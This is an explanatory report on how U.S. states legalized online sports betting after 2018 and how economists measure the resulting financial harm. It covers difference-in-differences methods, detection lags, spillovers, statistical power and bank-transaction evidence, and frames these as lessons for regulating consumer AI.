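# How quickly regulators can detect harm after a persuasive digital product is legalized: the record of online sports betting in the United States, and its use for consumer AI

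## How online sports betting was legalized and what counts as detecting its harm

Online sports betting, through a phone app or a website, was illegal in the United States outside Nevada for most of the internet's history. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law behind that ban, and states began to license betting apps one at a time. New Jersey's opened in August 2018, New York's in January 2022, and Missouri's in December 2025. California and Texas still have none. For years, some Americans have been able to bet legally on their phones while similar people a few miles away, across a state line, have not.

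Economists and health researchers have used that difference to work out how the apps affected the people who started using them. Their results, and the timing of those results, bear on how long regulators take to tell whether a persuasive digital product is hurting people after it is legalized. The same question now arises for consumer AI, meaning the chatbots, assistants and companion apps that companies offer directly to the public.

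### The 1992 ban and *Murphy*

In 1992, Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA), which stopped states from authorizing sports betting unless they already had it. This left Nevada, where sports betting had been legal since 1949, with a near-monopoly nationwide. A few other states kept limited forms of sports betting. Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026), a law firm's compilation of state rules, describes exemptions for Oregon and for Delaware, whose lottery had sold betting cards on National Football League games since 1976.

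New Jersey voters challenged the ban by approving a state constitutional amendment in 2011. The state lost the lawsuit that followed, then passed a revised law and went back to court (Goss and Mangrum, 2026, *Sports Betting Across Borders*). It won in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that PASPA violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Congress could still regulate sports betting directly, but it could not order the states to keep betting illegal.

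The ruling did not replace the ban with federal rules, so each state that wanted betting wrote its own law, set a tax and chose a regulator, on its own schedule.

### Launch dates and state counts

Delaware and New Jersey opened betting windows within a month of the ruling (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024, *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*). This was retail betting, which customers do in person at a casino, track or shop. Online access, the legal right to bet by phone or computer in a state, usually came later, and the gap varied a lot.

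| State | Retail betting began | Online access began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | June 2018 | August 2018 | 2 months |
| Delaware | June 2018 | January 2024 | 5 years 7 months |
| Pennsylvania | November 2018 | May 2019 | 6 months |
| New York | 2019 | January 2022 | over 2 years |
| Illinois | March 2020 | June 2020 | 3 months |
| Tennessee | never | November 2020 | n/a |
| Maryland | December 2021 | November 2022 | 11 months |
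| Ohio | January 2023 | January 2023 | none |

*Sports Betting States*, from the trade news site Legal Sports Report, lists when online sports betting launched in each state. It launched in two states in 2018, six in 2019, three in 2020, five in each year from 2021 to 2023, three in 2024, and only Missouri in 2025.

A state's launch date is a slightly imprecise starting point for measuring harm. Iowa made customers register in person until 2021, and Illinois did not repeal a similar rule until March 2022, so online betting in those states was less convenient at first. Florida's app opened in November 2021, shut down a month later because of a lawsuit, and came back in November 2023. Researchers also round launch dates. Hollenbeck and colleagues treat Pennsylvania as starting in January 2019, although its casinos took their first sports bets two months earlier. An error of that size matters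 a good deal when the harm appears within weeks, though hardly at all when it takes years.

Published counts of the states that allow online betting run from about 30 to 38, mostly because some writers count any legal betting as online betting. The two numbers are these:

- **Any legal sports betting:** 39 states and the District of Columbia. Foley & Lardner and USAFacts' *How much revenue does sports betting generate?* agree on this as of February 2026.
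- **Online access across the state:** 31 states and the District of Columbia. Legal Sports Report gives launch dates for 30 states, ending with North Carolina in March 2024, and Missouri makes 31.

The other eight are Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, North Dakota, South Dakota, Washington and Wisconsin. The betting apps in Mississippi, Montana and Washington work only on licensed premises, so they are still a form of retail betting. The counts are easy to mix up. Goss and Mangrum write that 38 states permit mobile betting, but their own simulation covers the 20 states without it in early 2025, which leaves 30.

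Wisconsin and Nebraska could have added to the number of states with online betting in 2026, but neither did. Wisconsin enacted an online betting law in April, but nobody can legally place a remote bet there until the state has negotiated with 11 tribes and federal regulators have approved the results (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Bet Locally*). A taxpayers' group has also sued to block the law, and oral argument is scheduled for April 20, 2027 (Oxendine, 2026, *Eight Wisconsin tribes join defense of mobile sports betting law*). Nebraska's voters rejected online betting in November by about 55% to 45%. DraftKings and FanDuel, two of the largest sportsbook companies, had each put $10.4 million into the campaign for it (Hong, 2026, *Nebraska voters block measures to legalize online sports betting*).

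### What makes a betting app persuasive

Before 2018, people who wanted to bet on sports had to find a bookie, use an offshore site or travel to Nevada. An app removes nearly all of that effort. After downloading it, passing identity and location checks, and depositing money, a customer can bet at any hour from anywhere in the state. Hollenbeck and colleagues cite earlier gambling research that links this kind of access to more frequent betting and higher spending.

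Operators can also contact customers first. They send notifications and text messages that invite bets, a practice common enough that Pennsylvania legislators have proposed to ban it. They give new customers free bets or match their first deposits. They also run VIP schemes for heavy bettors, because a small share of customers can produce most of the revenue. *Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* review in which 0.5% of customers at one major American sportsbook produced more than 70% of its revenue.

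Bets placed during play can settle in a minute or two, while a bet on the winner placed at the start of a game takes about three hours. A bettor can therefore lose, deposit again and chase the loss before halftime.

Parlays make the price of a bet hard to judge. A parlay combines several bets (the "legs") into one that pays only if every leg wins. If a sportsbook offers an even-chance bet on standard American terms, the customer risks $110 to win $100 and loses about 4.5% of the stake on average. A parlay of four such bets wins one time in 16, so a fair ticket would return 16 times the stake. At the standard price it returns about 13.3 times the stake, and the average loss is 17%. The customer sees a small stake and a large prize, but the ticket doesn't show the 17% average loss. The price is even harder to judge when the legs come from the same game, because the outcomes depend on each other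 (a quarterback's passing yards and his receiver's, for instance) and multiplying the odds of the legs no longer gives the fair price.

Sportsbooks keep a larger share of each dollar wagered than they used to. Industry revenue was about 5% of total wagers in 2017, 9% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Parlays are a likely cause of the increase, though the totals do not separate them from other bets.

Most users of a persuasive app may spend little on it. Sasaki and colleagues report that 60% of football bettors in the 2023–24 season accounted for 1% of sportsbooks' football revenue. Any harm is mostly among a minority of users, which makes it harder to detect in averages across everyone.

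### How fast the market grew

Americans legally wagered $4.9 billion on sports in 2017 and just over $121 billion in 2023, according to CBS News' *Online searches for gambling addiction surge as sports betting expands, study finds*. In 2023, 94% of wagers were online. S&P Global (2024) reported a slightly lower first count for that year, $119.8 billion. The total reached $147.9 billion in 2024, according to Front Office Sports' *Americans Bet $148 Billion on Sports in 2024, Up 23.6%*, and about $167 billion in 2025.

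That is a 34-fold rise in eight years, but it overstates how much more Americans bet. The 2017 figure covers only legal bets, almost all of them in Nevada, and nobody knows how much people were betting with bookies and offshore sites. Some of the growth is betting that moved from those to legal sportsbooks. Wagers also count the same money repeatedly, since a bettor who wins $50 and stakes it again adds to the total twice. Customers' losses are the sportsbooks' revenue, which was $16.89 billion in 2025, according to Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*, compared with roughly $250 million in 2017. The 2025 figure leaves out sportsbooks run by tribes, including all of Florida's mobile betting.

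Growth may now have stalled. Indian Gaming's *AGA Projects $29.5B in Legal Wagering on 2026 NFL Season* (2026) reports that the American Gaming Association, the industry's trade group, expected $29.5 billion in legal wagers on the 2026 football season, almost exactly the previous season's amount. The association complains of competition from prediction markets, exchanges where customers buy contracts that pay out on the result of an event. These exchanges operate under federal oversight and offer sports contracts in all 50 states. This complicates research on harm, because even states without legal sportsbooks now have betting apps.

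### The four lags

A hypothetical bettor downloads a betting app in month 1, when his state opens online betting. In month 14 he misses a car payment, and by month 17 his credit file shows the debt as 90 days overdue. In year 6 economists publish a study of credit files that includes his. If the state then limits deposits and the limit takes effect in year 8, four lags separate the launch from the correction.

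| Lag | What it measures | The invented bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Onset lag | From legal launch until harm occurs | 13 months |
| Recording lag | From when harm occurs until it enters a dataset that someone can analyze | 3 months |
| Publication lag | From when the data could show an effect until a finding is public | about 4 years |
| Response lag | From a public finding until a corrective rule takes effect | about 2 years |

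The three-month recording lag is realistic. Goss and Mangrum count a debt as delinquent once it is at least 90 days past due. Lenders typically report a late debt sooner, after one or two missed monthly payments, but the credit panel that Hollenbeck and colleagues use includes each person's file only for March, June, September and December.

Separating the lags is useful because they can be shortened in different ways. Faster reporting by lenders would shorten the recording lag but not the four years after it. A research team could shorten the publication lag by rerunning the same analysis every quarter, even with the same data sources.

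Real cases add two complications. First, one man's missed car payment is not evidence of harm from betting, since people miss car payments for many reasons. An effect can be detected only when enough bettors have fallen behind for the state's figures to diverge from those of states without betting apps. The publication lag therefore starts at some point after month 17, and choosing that point requires judging how much data would have been enough.

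The onset lag also depends on which harm is measured, so there is no single lag for "betting harm". Our bettor may have emptied his savings in month 6 and borrowed from his brother in month 10. His bank recorded his first deposit to the sportsbook on the day he made it. A researcher with bank data would put the onset of trouble well before month 14, and one who waits for bankruptcies would put it later.

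### Who has to do the detecting

In the invented case, the sportsbook could have noticed first because it records every deposit and bet. Sasaki and colleagues argue that operators already have the data to spot customers whose betting is escalating, from signs such as sudden jumps in deposits or unusually long sessions. They add that operators can use the same data to sell those customers more bets.

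Outsiders can detect harm in two senses. Researchers detect it when they publish a finding that separates the effect of legal betting from what would have happened without it, usually by comparing states that launched at different times. Authorities detect it when a body that can change license terms, advertising rules or taxes receives such a finding and accepts it as grounds to act. That acceptance can come years after publication, or not at all.

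They can occur separately even within one institution. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which does not license sportsbooks, published Goss and Mangrum's paper in its own series of staff reports, and the paper draws on the Bank's own panel of credit records. But the paper's opening page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect the Bank's position.

The type of agency that regulates sports betting varies by state. Foley & Lardner list the State Gaming Commission in New York, the state lottery in Virginia, the Racing Commission in Arkansas and the Department of Liquor and Lottery in Vermont. These agencies know about licensing and fair games, but household debt is outside their usual work, and some of them have a financial stake in the product. New Hampshire's lottery chose the online sportsbook that offered it the largest share of revenue, and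 DraftKings won with an exclusive contract that gives the state 51%. Sasaki and colleagues point out that states, like sportsbooks, gain in the short term when customers lose more. This is a reason to expect slow official detection, though it does not prove that any particular agency ignored harm.

The response lag ends on the day a corrective rule takes effect, which is when a bettor would first notice any difference. Unlike publication, the moment an agency becomes convinced usually has no date. Hearings and press releases are poor substitutes because many of them lead nowhere.

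## How comparing states that legalized at different times reveals harm

People fall behind on their debts for many reasons besides betting apps, so researchers estimate what would have happened without the apps by looking at states that did not have them.

### Two states and two periods

Suppose betting apps launch in one state but not in another. The table gives invented figures for the share of borrowers who are delinquent (at least 90 days overdue).

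| | Before launch | Two years after launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with apps | 10.0% | 11.5% | +1.5 points |
| State without apps | 12.0% | 13.2% | +1.2 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in delinquency in the state without betting apps from the change in the state with them. Delinquency rose by 1.2 points without apps and 1.5 points with them, which gives an effect of 0.3 points. Using only the state with apps would overstate the effect at 1.5 points. Comparing only the later rates would make the apps appear to reduce delinquency, because the state with apps had the lower rate both before and after the launch.

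The same subtraction can be done with real averages. Goss and Mangrum report that between early 2018 and early 2025, delinquency rose from 11.13% to 13.01% in states that legalized online betting and from 12.17% to 13.71% in states that did not. The increase was 0.34 percentage points larger in the states that legalized. Their full method gives a similar figure, 0.31 points, but the match is partly luck because the simple subtraction groups states that launched in 2018 with states that launched in 2024.

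### The parallel-trends assumption

The subtraction gives the right answer only if both states would have changed by the same amount without the apps. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The two states can start at different levels, as they do in the table. But if delinquency in the state with apps would have risen by 1.4 points anyway, the true effect is 0.1 points, and the subtraction overstates it as 0.3.

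Nobody can test the parallel trends assumption directly, because nobody can observe how a state with betting apps would have fared without them. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call it "fundamentally untestable". But researchers can check whether outcomes in the states moved together before the apps launched. If they did not, there is little reason to think they would have afterward, even without the apps. Callaway and Sant'Anna ran this check on their own example, the effect of minimum wages on teenage employment, and found evidence against parallel trends.

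States chose when to legalize betting, so those that legalized may have differed in other ways that affect delinquency. A state that was short of money, for example, might have legalized for the tax revenue and then had less to spend on its residents when the pandemic came. Delinquency would have risen there with or without betting. Hollenbeck and colleagues compared legalizing states with the others on 13 measures of unemployment and pandemic support. The only clear difference was that unemployment benefits lasted longer in the legalizing states (25.7 weeks against 23.9 in 2021), which would tend to hide harm. They also found no clear link between the date of legalization and local wages, unemployment or COVID cases. But with only about 50 jurisdictions, these checks would detect only large differences.

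### Event studies

An event study can show when harm became visible, which a single before-and-after estimate can't. It repeats the subtraction for every quarter, lining states up by time since launch rather than by calendar date, with the last quarter before launch as the zero point. If the estimates stay near zero before launch and climb from the fifth quarter after it, the harm became visible after about a year. In credit data, that year includes both the onset lag and the recording lag.

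Hollenbeck and colleagues estimated effects for eight quarters before launch and 16 after, and Goss and Mangrum for six before and 12 after. The later estimates rest on fewer states, because only the early adopters have had legal betting for long enough. Hollenbeck and colleagues' data end in June 2023, when only New Jersey, West Virginia and Pennsylvania had had online access for four years. Their four-year estimate therefore comes from three states that are close together. If it differs from the two-year estimate, the harm may have grown, or those three states may differ from the rest.

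The way software draws the plot can also mislead. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, showed that the default plots from several newer methods can have a kink at launch where the older kind of plot shows a straight line, because these defaults calculate the values before and after launch differently. Some compare each quarter before launch with the one just before it, but compare every quarter after launch with the last quarter before launch. Suppose delinquency in one state drifts up by 0.05 points a quarter relative to the others, starting years before launch. The plotted values before launch would all be 0.05, and those after it would climb to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The harm would appear to begin at launch, even though the drift did not change then.

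### Why the older regression can miss growing harm

States launched sports betting on many different dates, so researchers need a way to combine many comparisons. For years the standard tool was the two-way fixed-effects regression, which estimates a single effect of the policy after accounting for constant differences between states and for changes over time that all states share. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found it in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

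The regression can fail badly when effects grow over time. Suppose delinquency would have stayed at 10.0% everywhere without betting apps. The apps add 0.1 percentage points in their first year and 0.5 in their second. An early state launches the apps in year 2 and a late state in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Late state | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

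The apps do harm in every year and in both states. With these data, the regression takes the average of two comparisons:

- **From year 1 to year 2**, the early state rises by 0.1 points and the late state by nothing. The estimate is 0.1, which is correct.
- **From year 2 to year 3**, the late state launches and rises by 0.1 points. The early state serves as its control, but delinquency there is still climbing because of betting, and rises by 0.4 points. The estimate is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

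The average is −0.1, so the regression shows betting apps reducing delinquency. The trouble comes entirely from using a state that already has the apps as a control, which economists call a "forbidden comparison". In algebra, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that the regression's estimate in this three-year setting equals

½ × (late state's effect in year 3) + (early state's effect in year 2) − ½ × (early state's effect in year 3).

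The minus sign means that more harm in the early state by year 3 lowers the estimate. Early adopters are the most likely to get such negative weights, as the same two economists found in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018). *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which examines the problem for overdose deaths, adds that the regression can put too much weight on short-term effects. This is a problem for detecting betting harm because debts take time to go bad, and only the early adopters' data can show this.

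### How the newer estimators avoid the problem

Callaway and Sant'Anna never use a state that already has the policy as a control. They proceed in three steps:

1. Group states by launch date.
2. For each group and each later period, take the change in the outcome since the last period before launch, and subtract the change over the same time in states that have never launched, or have not launched yet. This gives a separate effect for every group in every period.
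3. Average those effects in whatever way answers the question. Averaging by time since launch gives an event study.

In the example above, the late state is a valid control for the early state in year 2, and the estimate is 0.1 points. By year 3 both states have apps, so neither is a valid control. If a third state never launches and stays at 10.0%, the method gives the correct estimates of 0.1 points in the first year after launch for both states and 0.5 points in the early state's second year.

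*Two-Way Fixed Effects, the Two-Way Mundlak Regression, and Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (Wooldridge, 2021) keeps the regression but estimates a separate effect for each launch group in each period, instead of a single effect. The researcher then averages these effects. Hollenbeck and colleagues used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Goss and Mangrum used Wooldridge's, which they describe as functionally equivalent but easier to extend.

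Concerns about the older regression can be overstated. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers with both the old and the new methods. The estimate changed sign in 12% to 15% of comparisons, and chance explained many of these changes. Hull put the probability that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at only 0.7% to 2.4%. The risk was lower where more of the sample never adopted the policy. This is reassuring for studies of betting, because 20 states still had no online betting in early 2025.

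The newer methods also give less precise estimates. In Hull's sample, standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance error, were 40% larger on average with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's. Offsetting that takes about twice as much data (1.4² ≈ 2). A regulator who wants an estimate that isn't biased when effects grow over time may therefore have to wait longer.

Standard errors also depend on what researchers count as an independent case. Hollenbeck and colleagues treated each county as an independent case. But states set betting policy, and a factory closure or a new state tax can affect many counties in a state at once. Treating New Jersey's 21 counties as 21 separate experiments probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Goss and Mangrum mostly grouped counties by state, which is safer, though they split a state into several groups if its counties gained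 access to legal betting on different dates.

### Bettors who cross state lines

Betting apps check where customers are when they bet, not where they live. Years before Missouri legalized sports betting, someone in Kansas City, Missouri, could drive into Kansas, place a bet and go home. If he then missed a car payment, it was counted in Missouri, which belonged to the control group of states without legal betting. Such spillovers raise delinquency in the control group and so make the apps look less harmful.

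To see how far this reached, Goss and Mangrum measured the distance from each county's population center to the nearest legal state. They then redrew the boundary of the affected area at distances from 10 to 100 miles. The extra betting was strongest close to the border and faded to roughly nothing by 60 miles. They settled on two zones with different jobs:

- **60 miles** keeps the control group clean. Counties in states without legal betting stop serving as controls once a state within 60 miles legalizes.
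- **15 miles** measures the spillover itself. A 10-mile zone gave larger estimates, but with more noise.

The method also assumes what Goss and Mangrum call "immunity", which means that once a state legalizes, its neighbors' betting laws no longer affect its residents. That seems reasonable, since few people would drive across a border to place bets they can place at home.

Correcting for spillovers changed the estimates little. The estimated increase in take-up, the share of people who start using the product because it became available, rose from 2.92 to 3.09 percentage points, and the effect on delinquency rose from 0.30 to 0.31. Spillovers therefore don't explain why the harm didn't show up sooner.

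The spillover estimates are harder to believe. Within 15 miles of a legal state, take-up rose by 0.44 percentage points and delinquency by 0.18. If betting caused the whole rise in delinquency, the rate among new bettors rose by about 41 percentage points, four times the figure for states with legal apps. Goss and Mangrum suggest that bettors in these counties lack the helplines and support groups that legal states pay for, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The 0.18-point rise could be due to chance, since its standard error is 0.14. Chance is a less plausible explanation for borrowers under 40, for whom the spillover effects on credit cards and auto loans are statistically significant. Border counties may also have changed for reasons other than betting.

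Researchers also have fewer clean controls as more states legalize. By the end of 2024 every state in the Northeast had legalized, so the remaining controls for New York or Massachusetts were in the South, the Midwest and the West. Each new launch makes the comparison a little less convincing, and once every state has launched, researchers can only use comparisons from earlier years.

### The pandemic

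Comparing states removes the effect of any shock that hits them all equally. The pandemic hit states unequally, and it arrived when sports betting had been legal for less than two years in the earliest states to legalize. Most American sports stopped in the spring of 2020. The federal government also paused student loan payments, and student loan delinquency fell below 1% and stayed artificially low for most of the study period. Few student loans could be recorded as delinquent during those years, even if borrowers were losing heavily on sports bets.

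Goss and Mangrum dealt with this by excluding the second quarter of 2020 and every state that launched before 2020. They argue that sports betting was a different product in the early market. The average bettor deposited less than $500 a quarter at the end of 2019 and more than $1,000 by mid-2021, after sportsbooks had spent heavily on their apps and advertising. Including the early states and the excluded quarter produces similar but somewhat smaller estimated effects.

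The argument is sensible, but the states that Goss and Mangrum leave out include New Jersey, West Virginia and Pennsylvania, the only three used in Hollenbeck and colleagues' estimate at a full four years. The last point in each study's plot therefore comes from different states. This makes any agreement between the studies stronger evidence than it would be if they covered the same states, and it means they can disagree without either being wrong.

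### Products that reach the control states

The control states, which stayed without legal betting apps, had some betting throughout. Before 2018, companies such as DraftKings and FanDuel sold daily fantasy sports, contests in which customers assemble teams of real athletes and win money based on how those athletes play. In the first quarter of 2018, 0.29% of households in the control states paid one of these companies online. By early 2025 the share was 1.28%, compared with 5.63% in the states that had legalized. Average spending per person in the control states rose from $0.89 to $13.30 a quarter. Some of that spending was on bets placed across state lines.

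Prediction markets are a more serious problem for researchers than cross-border betting. Cross-border betting fades with distance, so a study can exclude the counties near a border. Prediction markets operate nationwide, so no exclusion based on distance can produce a control group without access to them.

### How a small share of users dilutes the effect

Even with perfect controls, harm is hard to see in averages when few people use the product. The population-average effect is

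take-up × effect on users + (1 − take-up) × effect on everyone else.

If the product doesn't affect non-users, the second part is zero, and the population-average effect is the share of people who start using it times the effect on them. In Goss and Mangrum's figures, betting apps drew in 3.1% of the population and raised delinquency among those people by about 10 percentage points. The average increase across the whole population is therefore 0.031 × 10 = 0.31 points.

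They could not see which borrowers bet, so they calculated the 10 points by dividing the 0.31 they had measured by the 3.1%. This assumes that legalization did not affect non-bettors, which may be false. A bettor's wife can miss a payment because of his losses. Hollenbeck and colleagues also suspect that banks in states that legalized betting cut credit for people who never bet, because the banks cannot tell who does.

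The average effect per bettor also depends on who counts as a bettor. The 3.1% is the increase in households that deposit money in a given quarter. Goss and Mangrum cite surveys in which 10% and 15% of adults had bet online within the past year. If legalization had drawn in 10% of adults, the same 0.31 points would mean an average effect of about 3 points per bettor. If it had drawn in 15%, the average would be about 2 points.

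Dilution is expensive because of how sample size works. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of people in a study, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The number needed is proportional to

1 ÷ (take-up × effect on users)².

For a given effect on users, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share of people who use the product. If half the population uses it, a study of the whole population needs four times as many people as a study of users alone. If 3.1% use it, the study needs about 1,040 times as many.

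By the same arithmetic, prediction markets could shrink the measured effect. Suppose they attract 1.5% of people in the control states and nobody new in the states with betting apps, and harm each user as much as the apps do. The difference in take-up falls from 3.1 percentage points to 1.6, and the measured effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16. Detecting it would take nearly four times as much data, even though betting apps would harm their users just as much as before.

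### The smallest effect the data could show

By convention, a result is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would not find a significant result. For a study to have an 80% chance of finding one, known as 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is therefore about 2.8 times its standard error.

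Using credit files from 3,127 counties over nine years, Goss and Mangrum estimate an effect on delinquency of 0.31 points, with a standard error of 0.11. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is also 0.31 points. If that is the true effect, one in five equally precise studies would find no statistically significant result, even with this much data.

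The smallest increase in delinquency the study could reliably detect was about 10 percentage points among new bettors. A 5-point increase would still be a serious harm, since only 10.7% of borrowers were delinquent to begin with. But it would raise delinquency across the population by only about 0.16 points, and a study of this size would detect that about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, the study would report no significant effect, and a sportsbook's lobbyist could cite that result.

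The national estimate pools launches in about 20 states, so a single state has much less data. If each state's figures fluctuate about equally and independently, the standard error for one state is roughly √20 times as large, or about 0.5 points. The smallest effect the state could reliably detect is then 1.4 points across the population, or about 45 points among bettors. An effect of the size Goss and Mangrum found would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. This calculation is rough. A large state would not do much better, because a recession in California, for example, affects millions of borrowers at once, and averaging over more of them does not remove its effect.

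That calculation also assumes that the state has good comparison data from other states. A regulator who watches only the state's own delinquency rate would find harm harder to detect. In the states that never legalized, delinquency rose by about 1.5 points between early 2018 and early 2025, five times the estimated effect of betting. A state gaming commission's report that financial distress has not risen since launch is therefore almost no evidence of whether betting caused harm.

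Studying only the people most likely to bet does little to make harm easier to detect when most of the error comes from having too few people. Hollenbeck and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 39% of men aged 18 to 49 used betting apps, compared with 19% of all Americans. Studying only those men would roughly double the share of people in the sample who use the apps, which would cut the number of people needed to about a quarter. But these men are only about a quarter of adults, so the number of people available to study falls by about as much. The restriction helps more when statewide shocks cause most of the error.

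Regulators can avoid dilution by observing the users themselves. If a regulator could link sportsbook accounts to credit files, everyone in the sample would be a bettor, so the effect would not be averaged over people who don't bet. Goss and Mangrum identify such linked records as the way to get more precise estimates. The regulator would still need to compare bettors with similar people who had no access to the apps, because people who choose to bet may have run into financial trouble anyway.

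## Bank and card transactions: what changed in the first months

A bank records a deposit to a sportsbook on the day the customer makes it, so bank and card records are the fastest evidence on sports betting outside the sportsbooks' own data. Three research teams have used these records to study states that allowed online betting, and all three found that spending jumped almost at once. They disagree about how large the jump was and whether spending kept rising afterward, and the only team that traced where the money came from has revised its answer repeatedly.

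### The jump in deposits

Goss and Mangrum used data from more than 80 million anonymized bank and card accounts to count online payments to 13 sportsbook brands from early 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. In the first quarter after a launch, the share of households that deposited money rose by about 3 percentage points. It then dipped briefly and slowly climbed again.

The rise in take-up would have been detectable from a single state's launch. The average rise, 3.09 points, is 28 times its standard error. By the same rough calculation as for delinquency, the standard error for one state would be about 0.5 points, so a 3-point rise would still be six times the standard error.

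Total deposits rose roughly tenfold. (The regression estimate of 2.36 is in logarithms, and e^2.36 is 10.6.) Quarterly deposits averaged $2.50 per household before launch and rose by an average of $46 afterward. The increase was about $20 in the first quarter and grew in nearly a straight line to about $40 after three years, with no sign of leveling off. These dollar figures are not fully consistent, because the average of a rising series can't exceed its final value, so the upward trend is more reliable than any one amount.

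*Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post by the same two economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, adds that average deposits per bettor have been flat since 2022. Most of the growth since then has therefore come from more people betting.

### What households gave up

A jump in deposits could simply mean that people bet instead of going to the movies. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) tested this with records of households' betting, income, other spending and transfers to investment accounts. They randomly sampled about 230,000 households from the 10% of a data company's users with the longest and most complete records, and followed them until September 2023.

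The study applies difference-in-differences to all 26 online launches between August 2018 and that date, including the District of Columbia's. To limit spillovers, it excludes households in counties where betting was illegal but that bordered a state where it was legal. The main tables use the older two-way fixed-effects regression, but Baker and colleagues got similar results with a newer estimator.

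Legalization raised betting deposits by an average of $24.91 per household per quarter. About 13.9% of households in legal states bet, so the increase was $179 a quarter for each betting household, or a little over $700 a year. Fortune's *Americans are draining stock portfolios to shovel more money into sports betting*, published shortly before the study appeared in a journal, reported an increase of $1,100 a year. That figure must also be per betting household, because the average over all households in the study's 2024 draft was only about $100 a year. These averages depend on how long researchers follow households. In the 2024 draft, a straight-line fit rises from under $5 per household per quarter to $73 after four years.

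After 12 quarters, individual bettors were also depositing around eight times as much per quarter as when they started. The New York Fed's blog reports a flat average per bettor, which is compatible with this growth if newcomers keep arriving and start with small amounts.

Households' net investment, meaning deposits to taxable brokerage accounts minus withdrawals, fell by $53 a quarter, or about 14% of the average. The money for betting did not come out of other gambling. Lottery spending rose among households that had recently overdrawn their accounts, and online poker spending barely changed. Total household spending did not change detectably, although people spent more on restaurants, cable and entertainment and less on other things.

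That drop took two to three years to become noticeable. Deposits changed in the first months, and investment did not.

Some of the lost investment was close to gambling, but people also cut back on ordinary long-term saving. Net deposits to Robinhood, a trading app popular with young investors, fell by more than 30%, though most of the missing dollars would have gone to traditional brokerages. Deposits to robo-advisors, which put customers' savings into diversified index funds, fell by about 22%.

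Baker and colleagues found weaker support in tax returns for the whole country. They found no average effect on the share of taxpayers who reported capital gains or losses, though the share fell among those with incomes below $50,000 relative to everyone else. The measure is crude, since someone who halves his investments still reports a gain when he sells shares, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the average effect on investment.

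### Households with little savings

Baker and colleagues classed a household as low-savings if it had saved less than the median over the previous year. These households increased their betting by about half as many dollars as other households did, but the share of income they spent on it was about a third larger. Their net investment fell by 41% of the sample average.

Credit card balances in low-savings households rose by $368 relative to those in other households, about 8% of the average balance, and their card payments fell by about $550 a quarter. Overdrafts became more frequent, particularly among households already short of money.

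The finding on card debt is the least certain. Baker and colleagues could see balances for only about 15% of their households, at most four times each, and estimated the rest from card transactions. Payments and overdrafts are better measured because they appear directly in the bank records. Overdrafts are also an early sign of distress, often appearing well before a debt is 90 days overdue.

### How much investment each dollar of betting displaces

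The most quoted number in this research has changed a great deal:

| Version | Reported fall in investment per dollar bet |
|---|---|
| July 2024 draft | slightly over $2 |
| November 2024 draft | $0.99 |
| 2026 journal version | about $0.20, among the heaviest bettors |

Front Office Sports' *New Study Shows ‘Far-Reaching’ Financial Pain of Sports Gambling* reported the July figure. It seems to have come from dividing the fall in investment ($53) by the rise in betting ($25), which gives about 2.1. Both dollar amounts are still in the November draft.

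The 99-cent estimate comes from a different comparison. Men do about three-quarters of sports betting, so Baker and colleagues identified households that shopped mostly at stores with mostly male customers. After launch, these households bet more than others in the same state and invested $41 less per quarter, which works out to 99 cents less invested for each extra dollar bet. A statewide slump can't explain this result, because both groups live in the same state. The estimate could still be wrong if households with male shopping habits changed how they invested for some other reason just as the apps arrived.

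An estimate well above $1 should have raised suspicion, because a household that deposits a dollar in a betting app is at most a dollar poorer. A two-dollar fall in investment must have some other cause as well. Extra restaurant meals and game tickets may account for part of it. But the November draft also estimates a fall of $3.07 per dollar bet for low-savings households, which is hard to believe as an effect of betting alone.

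The study was published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026. It covers 184,000 households and finds that net investment fell by 20%, according to an announcement from Brigham Young University, where two of the economists work (BYU's *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*). The heaviest bettors cut their investment deposits by more than half, but that reduction equaled only about 20 cents for every dollar they put into a betting app.

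The 20-cent figure describes only the heaviest bettors, so it does not straightforwardly correct the 99-cent figure. Their low ratio makes sense because they can bet more than they used to invest. Someone who used to invest $300 a quarter and now deposits $1,500 in a betting app can cut investment by at most $300, or 20 cents per dollar bet.

Baker and colleagues find in every version of their paper that betting reduces investment, and their estimate of the overall fall has grown. The claim that betting displaces saving dollar for dollar is much less certain. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they say the effects occur among frequent bettors and low-savings households, and they no longer mention card debt or overdrafts. BYU still reports in its announcement that households with little savings took on more card debt.

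### Spending as a share of income

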